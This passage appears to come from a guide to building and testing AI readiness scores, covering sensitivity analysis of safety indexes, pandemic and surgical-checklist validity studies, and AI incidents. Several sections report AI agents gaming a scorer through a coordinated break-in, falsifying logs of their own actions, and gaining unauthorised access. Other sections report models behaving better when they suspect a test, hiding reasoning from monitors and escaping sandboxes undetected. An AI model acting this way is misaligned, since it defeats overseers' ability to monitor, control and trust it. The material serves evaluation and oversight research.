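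Defenders of judgment can reply that fixed lists go out of date. CMMC still uses the second revision of the federal standard it is based on, although the standards agency published a third in 2024. Most of OpenAI's policy dates from 2023, as Axios notes, and the company found that it needed rewriting just as a model reached the policy's highest level. Fixed lists can also reward paperwork. Under the eCFR text, an assessor may not accept a draft policy as evidence, so a contractor can lose points for an unfinished document even if its staff already do what the document describes.

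This reply is a good argument against fixing a list of safeguards for years, but a much weaker one against fixing a pass mark for a single release. A committee can let engineers choose the safeguards and still write down, before anyone runs the tests, what share of attempts may get through on each pathway. OpenAI's efficacy thresholds could serve this purpose if the company published them, or showed them to an outside reviewer where publication would help attackers.

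Some properties, such as whether a model would hide its aims from its developers, don't yet have a usable pass mark. People have to judge these, and the most important rule is the one for when they can't agree or don't know. OpenAI has a default for such cases when it monitors its own training runs. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that a highest-priority alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

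## Testing whether the verdict survives other reasonable choices

To reach a verdict, a committee must choose whose scores to use, how to weight them, which formula to apply and where to set the threshold. Another careful committee could choose differently. These choices don't need much defence if the other committee would still reach the same verdict. Otherwise, the first committee should be able to say which choice its verdict depends on and why it made that choice.

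### Varying every choice at once

In 2005 Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola, who later helped write the OECD handbook, described a way to test an index for this. Applied to a readiness verdict, it has five steps:

1. List the choices that a reasonable person could have made differently.
2. Give each choice a range, such as two formulas, the weights of several experts or the scores of both raters.
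3. Pick an option at random for every choice, recalculate the verdict, and repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report how often the verdict changes. This is uncertainty analysis.
5. Calculate how much each choice contributes to the changes. This is sensitivity analysis.

System A is simple enough to test without random draws. Suppose one rater scored its theft protection 0.2, the other scored it 0.6, and they never agreed. The committee also can't decide whether to use the arithmetic or geometric mean, or whether to give theft protection a weight of 0.2 or 0.4. That makes eight versions of the calculation, each with a pass mark of 0.75.

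| | Theft protection scored 0.2 | Theft protection scored 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, weight 0.2 | 0.76, admitted | 0.84, admitted |
| Arithmetic mean, weight 0.4 | 0.62, rejected | 0.78, admitted |
| Geometric mean, weight 0.2 | 0.67, rejected | 0.83, admitted |
| Geometric mean, weight 0.4 | 0.49, rejected | 0.77, admitted |

Five versions admit System A and three reject it.

Changing one choice at a time, a common way to test this, gives a misleading answer here. Starting from the top left cell, changing only the formula or only the weight reverses the verdict, but changing only the theft score leaves the system admitted. The committee would conclude that the raters' disagreement over the theft score doesn't matter. The whole table shows that it matters most, since every version admits the system with a theft score of 0.6 and only one does with a score of 0.2.

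### Two measures of influence

Let Y be 1 if a version admits the system and 0 if it rejects it, and let Xᵢ be one of the choices. The first-order sensitivity index is

Sᵢ = Var[E(Y | Xᵢ)] / Var(Y).

This is the formula for effective importance, applied to a choice instead of an indicator. It gives the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the committee settled that choice and left the others open.

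The total index looks at the opposite case:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | every choice except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y).

The total-effect index of a choice is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the committee settled every other choice. If the index is close to zero, the committee can stop arguing about that choice.

With all eight versions equally likely, System A gives these values:

| Choice | First-order index | Total index |
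|---|---|---|
| Score for theft protection | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Formula | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Weight on theft protection | 0.07 | 0.27 |

The total index is higher than the first-order index because the choices interact. For instance, the choice of formula changes the verdict only if theft protection scores 0.2 and has a weight of 0.2. The committee should therefore repeat the theft test before it holds another meeting on formulas.

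A real assessment has too many combinations of choices to list. According to the OECD handbook, the usual estimate takes n(k + 2) recalculations, where k is the number of choices and n is typically in the hundreds or thousands. With six choices and an n of 1,000, that is 8,000 recalculations, which is very little work for a computer.

### An index that failed the test

The handbook applies the method to the same index of technological achievement in 23 countries that it uses to compare weighting methods. It varies the normalisation, the weighting method, the expert who supplies the weights, and the formula (arithmetic mean, geometric mean or a form of pairwise outranking). Most runs also leave out one of the eight indicators.

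On average, countries moved almost three places from their original ranks, and those in the middle of the ranking moved most. The handbook concludes that the index is not a robust measure of technological achievement if these choices reflect real disagreement among experts. The table shows what influenced the average shift in rank.

| Choice | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.245 | 0.425 |
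| Leaving out an indicator | 0.148 | 0.435 |
| Which expert set the weights | 0.068 | 0.402 |
| Weighting method | 0.038 | 0.327 |
| Normalisation | 0.000 | 0.008 |

The aggregation formula has the largest effect on its own. With equal weights, Korea came fifth under the arithmetic mean, ninth under outranking and sixteenth under the geometric mean. The choice of normalisation method hardly matters, so the index's builders could use any of those tested.

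The weighting method has a small first-order index but a large effect in combination with other choices. The Netherlands ranked highest, at about sixth, when the geometric mean was paired with weights from budget allocation, and lowest, at about sixteenth, when outranking was paired with weights from pairwise comparison. The first-order indices add up to 0.5, so about half of the variance comes from combinations like these.

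### What to do with a fragile verdict

The remedy depends on what the disagreement is about. A disputed score is a question of fact, so the committee can look for more evidence. If repeating the theft test supports a score of 0.6, System A passes under all four remaining versions, and the committee doesn't have to decide which mean to use.

More testing won't settle a dispute about the formula. The OECD recommends that index builders agree on one at the start. When the handbook repeated its analysis with the arithmetic mean fixed, the ranking was much steadier, though that run also covered 72 countries, so the comparison isn't strict. But agreeing on a bad formula would steady a ranking just as much, so the choice needs a reason. A safety committee is better placed than most index builders to find one because it can check how its controls depend on one another. As with the weights, it should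 choose the formula before anyone sees the results.

If several defensible versions still disagree, counting them is a poor way to decide, because someone who wanted a particular verdict could get it by choosing which versions to include. Five of the eight versions admit System A, which does not mean that it has a 63% chance of being safe. Adding the minimum as a third formula would add four versions that all reject the system, and the share admitting it would fall to 5 in 12.

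The committee should ask what happens if the lenient versions are wrong. If the company could undo the harm, "ready on conditions" may be a reasonable verdict. For example, the company could limit access to a small group until it has repeated the disputed test. But it can't undo the theft of model weights, so a dispute about theft protection is a reason to wait.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in SaferAI's ratings

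Published indexes can be tested in the same way. SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks weight four areas equally and put Anthropic one point ahead of OpenAI.

| | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 | 32.4 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 | 33.0 | 28 |

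OpenAI leads on the geometric mean and the minimum because its scores are more even. Anthropic's lead on the arithmetic mean comes from governance. If governance had a weight below about 19% and the other areas split the rest equally, OpenAI would lead on the arithmetic mean too.

If every possible set of weights is equally likely, including extreme ones that nobody would propose, Anthropic leads with 57% of them on the arithmetic mean and 41% on the geometric mean. OpenAI always leads on the minimum, which doesn't depend on the weights. These scores don't support any claim about which company has the better framework.

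They do support the claim that Anthropic and OpenAI have more complete frameworks than G42, the company in third place. Anthropic scores higher than G42 in all four areas, so it stays ahead with any weights and any of the three formulas. OpenAI scores higher in three areas and slightly lower in governance, and on the arithmetic mean it stays ahead of G42 with 99% of the possible weights. The formula matters more for lower-ranked companies. xAI is eighth of twelve on the arithmetic mean but ties for last on the minimum, because it scores only 5% for risk treatment.

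This recalculation varies only the last step and leaves each area's score, itself a weighted average of many criteria, unchanged. Stelling and colleagues published the underlying scores and weights, so readers can test those choices too.

### Seven reviewers and 37 indicators

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than published policies. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and its Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

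- Risk assessment (6 indicators), such as tests for dangerous capabilities.
- Current harms (9), including safety benchmarks, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4), using SaferAI's indicators.
- Existential safety (4), including plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.
- Governance and accountability (4), mainly protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10), such as publishing the instructions given to models.

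The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in each domain, although not every expert graded every domain. The institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so each expert decided which indicators mattered most. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the American scale, where A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A− is 3.7 and F is 0. A company's domain score is the average of the experts' grades for that domain, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

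Leaving the weights to experts lets a reviewer respond to a serious incident that fixed weights would obscure, but it also makes the index hard to test. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the ranking would change if one reviewer were left out, or whether a strict reviewer happened to grade only some domains. In the OECD's example, the choice of expert had a total sensitivity index of 0.40.

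### Recomputing the grades

Outsiders can still vary the last step, using the letters printed for each domain.

| Company | Published score | Mean of the six letters | Geometric mean of the letters | Lowest letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.45 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.05 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.87 | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0 | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0 | F |
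| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0 | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0 | F |

The averages of the letter grades are all lower than the published scores, apparently because the institute rounds down when it converts scores to letters. For example, Anthropic's 2.66 is printed as a C+ (2.3), though it is much closer to a B− (2.7). The rounding reverses the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, whose published scores differ by 0.01.

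Scoring each company by its lowest grade ties Anthropic and OpenAI at D+, their grade for existential safety, and gives six of the nine companies an F. The geometric mean gives the same six a zero, because an F counts as zero and makes the whole product zero. Meta, with one F, therefore scores the same as Mistral, with five.

That result is mostly an artefact of the scale. An F covers every score from 0 to just under 0.7, and at least one of Mistral's five Fs must be above zero, because its published score is 0.33. If Meta's F stood for 0.35, the middle of the range, its geometric mean would be 0.99. Using a geometric mean here requires the unrounded domain scores.

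The order of the top four is much more stable. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is higher than Meta's. No set of weights on the letter grades can reverse any of these rankings. With the unrounded scores, putting enough weight on risk assessment could move OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, because the institute says OpenAI leads in that domain, where the top three companies all have a C+.

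OpenAI's overall grade shows how little a letter can mean near a boundary. The Future of Life Institute's summary table lists the company's score of 2.28 as a C, but the text above the table in the results chapter calls it a C+. Rounding down makes it a C, which is also the grade in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous winter, gave OpenAI 2.31 and a C+. The company fell from a C+ to a C over 0.03 points, in an edition that also added a reviewer and two indicators, so the change is too small to be meaningful.

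### Why the indexes disagree about Meta

SaferAI ranks Meta just above Google DeepMind, but two other indexes put Google DeepMind well ahead. The institute scores Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32, and AI Lab Watch (2025) scores them 21% and 5%.

Different weights can't explain this. Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories and all six of the institute's domains, so no weights would put Meta ahead in either index. SaferAI's order is more sensitive to the weights. Google DeepMind does better on risk treatment and Meta does better on the other three areas, so Google DeepMind would lead if risk treatment counted for more than about 34% of the score.

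The main reason is that the indices count different evidence. SaferAI scores only written commitments, while AI Lab Watch gives 27% of its weight to risk assessment, where it counts tests that companies have actually carried out, and 14% to helping safety research.

| AI Lab Watch category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | Points added to Google DeepMind's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 1% | 7.6 |
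| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 3.9 |
| The other five categories | 59% | 4% to 26% | 0% to 2% | 4.9 |

Those two categories account for 70% of the gap. Averaging the three indexes would mix what the companies have promised with what they have done.

Different evidence doesn't explain everything, though. For its safety frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but its own reviewers did the scoring, giving Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. Timing may be one reason, since both companies had updated their frameworks before the reviewers saw them. The reviewers' judgment may be another. They praised Meta's analysis of threats but objected that its framework narrows which risks count and doesn't disclose its thresholds. The published material doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

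Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" in the announcement *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, and described the scorecard as mostly a collection of information. Readers can sensibly use all three indexes this way, because the entries behind the scores usually explain why the totals disagree.

### A switch between average and worst case

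A dashboard from September 2026 lets readers change some of the assumptions. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) organises 19 public benchmarks under four risks from the EU Code of Practice: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The project is independent and doesn't certify compliance with the Code.

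The researchers varied each of 1,188 test items by rewording it, changing its tone, framing it differently, asking the model to reconsider its answer, and placing the request in a simulated workplace with documents and a conversation history. The average setting uses the results from all these conditions. The worst-case setting takes the lowest score for each item and averages those scores.

All 18 models score lower on the worst-case setting, by between 14.8 and 36.6 points. Here are four of them:

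| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88 | 73 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72 | 50 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 36 |

The last three look the same on average, but Llama is much easier to push into a bad answer by varying the request. Ranking the models by worst case instead of average still changes little, and Llama drops only from eleventh to thirteenth. The choice matters far more when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 60, sixteen of the models would pass on average but only seven on the worst case. A regulator comparing models could use either measure, but someone approving a release has to decide which one fits the threat. The worst case is the better guide when an attacker can rephrase a request as often as they like.

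Worst-case scores fall as testers add conditions, so two of them are comparable only if the testers put equal effort into finding failures. If a model handles each of five versions of a request 90% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will handle all five only 59% of the time. Some of the low scores may also come from faulty rewriting of the test items. A human reviewer judged that 83% of a sample of 96 rewritten items still tested the original harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did.

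Even in the "worst case," the dashboard averages across items and then across the four risks rather than applying a weakest-link rule. In the published overview, Anthropic's overall score of 73.5 combines 85.7 for weapons with 59.8 for manipulation. Because of this averaging, a model could give one catastrophic answer with almost no effect on its overall score.

A slider adds the model's capability. With s as the safety score, c as a capability score from 0 to 100, and w as the weight on capability, the result is

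score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w.

Suppose one model has a safety score of 85 and a capability score of 60, and another has 70 and 20. If capability has no weight, the first model leads, 85 to 70. Once the weight on capability, w, passes about 0.22, the second model leads because it is less capable and could do less damage. Potential damage is relevant to risk, but the combined score mixes how often a model misbehaves with how much harm it could do. Someone using the slider to choose a safeguard would need the two figures separately.

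The dashboard's scores also conflict with the institute's grades on xAI. Both xAI models score above both Google models tested, on either setting, while the institute gives xAI an F and Google DeepMind a C. The dashboard measures answers to test requests. The institute's reviewers also considered the company's conduct, including reports that people had used xAI's Grok to make nude images of others without their consent.

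### Stable for the wrong reason

Suppose the repeat of the theft test confirms a score of 0.6 for System A. The system now passes under both means and both weights, so comparing them shows no remaining uncertainty in the verdict. Yet the system still lets through 40% of theft attempts, twice the share that the committee's limit on harm allows. All four versions wrongly admit it because in each one, good misuse controls can make up for poor theft protection.

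A sensitivity analysis tests only the choices that analysts include in it. The OECD's version leaves out one indicator at a time, which can show that a result depends too heavily on one measurement, but not how an indicator that nobody collected would change the result. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a gap of this kind, since it can't assess what companies invest in protecting their models' weights, which they rarely disclose. Its top four companies stay in the same order under any weighting of the domain grades, but that order is almost no evidence of whose model would be easiest to steal.

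Readers may not notice such gaps. When Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their dashboard, 20 said they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 said they understood what the scores did not represent. The sample was small and the answers were self-assessments. Still, letting people switch between two formulas may make them more confident in a score without making them ask what it leaves out. A committee can guard against this by comparing its indicators with its list of harm pathways before any recalculation, and by treating a pathway with no indicator as a missing score.

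## Checking scores against what happens after deployment

A readiness score can stay about the same under every reasonable formula and still fail to predict harm. Testing whether it predicts harm requires comparing scores with what happened after release. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score, fixed beforehand, predicts a later outcome.

### How to test a score

1. Fix the score. The committee records it on the day of release, so that nobody can later adjust it to fit events.
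2. Define the outcome. An example is "confirmed cases of successful misuse in the first year", with a named person who decides which cases count.
3. Compare the two. With many systems, the question is whether higher scores go with less harm. With one system, the committee can compare the harm it predicted with the harm that occurred.
4. Adjust for exposure and reporting. Exposure is how much opportunity for harm there was, and reporting is how much of the harm anyone noticed.

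System B shows how the third step works for a single system. If its four misuse controls fail independently, about eight of the 1,000 misuse attempts each year should get through. Twelve successful attempts in a year would not prove this prediction wrong, because twelve or more would occur by chance in about 12% of years. Twenty or more would occur by chance in only about one year in 3,000, so if twenty attempts succeeded, the committee should conclude that the controls are weaker than it thought or tend to fail together.

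The fourth step can reverse a comparison, as these invented figures show.

| | System A | System B | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents found | 12 | 9 | A |
| Conversations | 4 million | 2 million | |
| Incidents found per million conversations | 3 | 4.5 | B |
| Share of incidents that the developer detects | 30% | 90% | |
| Estimated incidents per million conversations | 10 | 5 | A |

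The last line comes from

true rate = incidents found / (exposure × share detected).

The share of cases that monitors detect is the hardest figure to get. A developer can estimate it by planting known cases and counting how many its monitors find, although real attacks may be better hidden than the planted cases.

A committee that rejects low-scoring systems never learns how much harm they would have done, so it can compare scores with outcomes only for systems above the pass mark. Within that narrower range, even a score that predicts harm well across all systems may correlate only weakly with it.

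### The Global Health Security Index meets a pandemic

Public health offers an unusually clean test because the score came out just before the COVID-19 pandemic. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, developed with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on preparedness for epidemics, using 140 questions in six categories. The average was 40.2, and the United States came first with 83.5.

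The first results did not support the index. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared it with reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to July 1, 2020. The correlation was weak (0.31) and in the wrong direction, as countries with higher scores tended to have more reported deaths. In a model with several explanatory variables, the index was not a significant predictor, but the share of people aged 65 or over was. Each extra percentage point in that share was associated with a 10% higher death rate.

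Haider and colleagues also looked at how quickly countries found their first case. The risk of importing cases from China, which they estimated from air travel, explained about 63% of the variation once they excluded Nepal as an outlier, and the index added very little.

The Joint External Evaluation, a separate assessment linked to the World Health Organization (WHO), did no better at predicting deaths in the same tests, although its scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the index. Two scorecards that agree may share a mistake, so agreement between indexes of AI companies would be weak evidence that any of them predicts harm.

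Other early studies reached similar results. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published tests of the index against the epidemic found that it failed, and several found higher mortality in countries with higher scores.

The result depended heavily on when the comparison was made. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between score and death rate was +0.52. It had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that higher scores went with lower death rates, as the index's builders would have expected.

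Differences in reporting and age explain part of the puzzle. Countries with good health systems count more of their dead, and many of them have old populations. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both. Their analysis of 183 countries used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years. With these corrections, better-prepared countries generally had lower mortality. Some of the researchers worked for NTI, as the GHS Index website acknowledges, so they had an interest in the result.

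*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) shows each correction separately. The table gives the change in death rates for each 10% increase in the index, 300 days after a country's first reported case, with pre-pandemic income held constant.

| Death rate used | Change per 10% on the index | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
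| Corrected for under-reporting | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Corrected for under-reporting and age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no change |

The corrections reverse the direction of the relation, but even the last interval includes no change. The fully corrected relation was stronger at 100 days (16% lower).

The index may also be mostly a measure of wealth. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Across all 59 countries, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. The relation weakened when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, and in most years it was no longer significant in either group, but splitting the sample also makes a real relation harder to detect. The study used the 2021 edition of the index, which appeared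 during the pandemic, so it does not meet the first condition of the test.

The index probably has some predictive value, but much less than a reader of the 2019 ranking would have assumed. The corrected analyses call for some caution because researchers published them after the simple comparison had failed, and anyone who tries enough corrections will find one that makes a score look predictive. A careful analyst would have chosen to correct for age and under-reporting in 2019, though. A safety committee should write down its own corrections before any incidents occur.

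Haider and colleagues suggest adding a measure of the population's health to the index. That would help forecast deaths, but it would make the index a worse measure of what governments have done to prepare. For AI, the number of attackers is comparable to the population's age. A score for the controls should leave it out, even though a forecast of harm has to include it.

### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

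The second case is a single control, WHO's surgical safety checklist. The team goes through its 19 items aloud, some before anaesthesia, some before the first cut and the rest before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming the patient's identity and counting the instruments.

In 2009 researchers reported outcomes for several thousand patients at eight hospitals in eight countries, before and after the hospitals introduced the surgical checklist. Deaths fell by 47%, from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications fell by 36%. *Surgical checklists* calls evaluations of the checklist "overwhelmingly positive", though it also describes problems with how some hospitals use it.

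Ontario then made the checklist mandatory. A study published in 2014 compared three months before adoption with three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. Deaths within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a relative fall of about 8.5% that chance could explain. The confidence interval ran from a fall of about 20% to a rise of 3%, so the study was large enough to have detected an effect as large as the one in 2009.

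Several explanations are available:

- The Ontario hospitals may already have been good. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, which found almost 30% lower odds of death after adoption at a Chilean hospital, suggests that the checklist mainly helps where care has not yet reached a high standard.
- Teams may have completed the form without changing how they worked. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, in *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists to facilitate teamwork and behavior change*, say that effective use requires changes in behaviour. They built a twelve-part programme for hospitals in South Carolina around this idea.
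- Three months may be too short for new habits to form.
- The 2009 figure may be too high. The study had no comparison group, so other improvements at the same hospitals could have contributed.

Scotland offers a better comparison. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that surgical mortality there fell by 36.6% with the introduction of the checklist, with no similar improvement among patients who did not have surgery. A general trend in Scottish hospitals is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the checklist was part of a national safety programme, so we can't attribute the whole fall to the checklist alone.

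Comparing patients who got the checklist with patients who didn't is more likely to mislead. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* reports 62% lower mortality with the checklist, but surgeons may skip a checklist in a desperate emergency, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

An index of hospital safety would probably have given all these hospitals full marks for having a checklist, although the checklist's effect on deaths ranged from large to undetectable. An assessor would learn more from watching a sample of operations than from reading completed forms.

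### Controls that existed on paper

AI has nothing like these studies yet, but it has incidents that reveal what a tick on a list was worth.

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without the model card that its safety framework had promised. A model card is a developer's public account of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. xAI published the card the following month, too late for outsiders to use it in judging the release. Stelling and colleagues list such gaps between commitments and practice as one limitation of their ratings.

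xAI's promise to publish a card gave outsiders no evidence that it had run its tests or released the model with safeguards, but the missing card doesn't show that it failed to do either. An assessor can set a deadline for each promise, so that a promised card earns credit as a promise until the model is released, and none after that if the card is still missing.

The isolation control failed in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents through a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at the company investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000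 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

Each agent had its own isolated environment, so an assessor who inspected one of them could have marked isolation as present. But the agents shared a service that let them contact each other. A test of one agent alone would probably have missed this weakness, because there would have been no other agent to contact. Such tests also underestimated what the control had to contain, because the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone.

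During the incident, agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, always on a small scale. A committee that counts incidents from logs should therefore ask whether the system it is assessing can alter those logs.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests.

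Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for such cases and found three incidents. It then discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth. After that it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The number of incidents a company reports depends on how hard it looks, so a comparison between Anthropic and a less thorough company after the first scan would have reflected that difference in effort.

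### One error behind many scores

The connected simulation spoiled one group of tests. Other errors can affect almost all of them. If a model can tell that it is in a test, and behaves better when it can, every test of its behaviour will give too good a result. With f as the true failure rate in use, and r as the share of test cases in which the model recognises the test and behaves well for that reason, the measured rate is

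measured failure rate = (1 − r) × f.

If r is 0.9, a model that fails 20% of the time in use will fail only 2% of the time in tests. A committee that runs ten different tests will then see ten scores of about 0.98. Their arithmetic mean, geometric mean and minimum will also be about 0.98, so the verdict will be very stable in the sensitivity analysis.

Running more tests hardly helps. If each of n tests has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of the tests has an error variance of

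σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With σ at 0.1 and independent errors, averaging ten tests reduces the typical error to 0.03. If the errors are correlated with ρ at 0.5, the typical error is still 0.07, and more tests will barely reduce it. Common-cause failure limits the benefit of redundant controls in the same way, but here it is the tests that share errors, and the controls themselves may still work independently.

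Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation.

That figure can't be used as r in the formula, because a model can consider the possibility and then act as it would have anyway. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a closer measure from Anthropic's system card. An analysis of the model's internal workings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how large the effect on behaviour was, or even about its direction.

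Experiments that change only what a model is told can measure how much its behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while the earlier Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. The work covers a single task and peralice calls it very tentative, but the nearly fivefold difference for Fable 5.2 is too large for a committee to ignore.

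Evaluation scores can also understate how safely a model behaves in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did, and the results moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A model may fail an evaluation because it misunderstands the test, a problem that wouldn't arise in real use.

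A committee can treat all the behavioural tests as one body of evidence, since they may all share the same flaw. It shouldn't just subtract a few points from every behavioural score. It can also look for other kinds of evidence, such as weight protection and the completeness of logs, which don't depend on how the model behaves in a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with adversarial audits and with monitoring during training and deployment, and discusses the limits of each. Monitoring real use is the most direct check, but it has a similar problem. OpenAI's agents write noticeably less of their reasoning when they know they are being monitored, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

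### When a score becomes a target

A score can also stop being a good measure once people work to raise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If a regulator counts completed surgical checklists, a hospital can improve its figures by completing more forms without making surgery safer.

An AI developer can game a well-known jailbreak test by training a model on its prompts. A model that used to refuse 80% of both the test prompts and new ones might then refuse 95% of the test prompts but only 82% of new ones. A committee that had kept some prompts secret would notice the difference. The comparison works only if the secret prompts are as hard as the public ones. Astra did worse on SecureBio's requests than on OpenAI's own jailbreak prompts, but differences between the two sets could explain that without any gaming.

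Models may also pursue the score. The agents in the Hugging Face incident put much of their effort into fooling the scorer, partly because many had accidentally impossible tasks. When peralice's grading program marked some of Fable 5.2's answers as cheating, the marks looked like errors at first because the model had described its solutions incorrectly. An assessor who relied on the model's description would have overruled correct grades.

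Keeping everything secret would be a poor response, because Stelling and colleagues argue that public ratings can push companies to improve and show them which gaps to close. A reasonable division is to publish the criteria and keep the individual test items private. This works less well for written commitments, which have no test items to withhold, so a company can meet the criterion by copying the ideal wording into its policy. The "in place" and "working" columns cover whether the company has changed anything else.

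### When a score expires

Even an honest score goes out of date. Stelling and colleagues point out that new attack methods can make it necessary to update safeguards when the model itself hasn't changed. Take a misuse classifier that blocked 90% of harmful answers at release. Attackers then discover a technique that it blocks only 10% of the time, and soon 30% of attempts use it. The classifier now blocks

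0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, or 66%.

A new model can have the same effect on an old control. AISI tested whether models could break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A good score for the monitor based on those earlier models would not be valid for this one.

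Mythos 5.2 also refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The result is therefore a reason to retest the monitor, but it is not an estimate of what would happen in deployment.

A fixed expiry date deals with slow changes, such as attackers gaining experience, but sudden changes call for rescoring before that date. A committee should rescore a control when the developer updates the model or the control, gives the model new tools, opens the model to new users or learns of an attack that works. It should also rescore whatever depends on that control. For instance, if a new product bypasses the logs, the score for the monitor that reads them is out of date too.

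### Warning signs while outcomes are scarce

Nobody appears to have published a study that records readiness scores for a group of AI systems before release and then compares them with the harm that occurs afterward. The papers on the ML Test Score and the ProofAgent Index don't make that comparison. Lists of incidents, such as the 1,200 behind the CORTEX formula, don't include how many similar systems ran without trouble, so they can't be used to calculate an incident rate.

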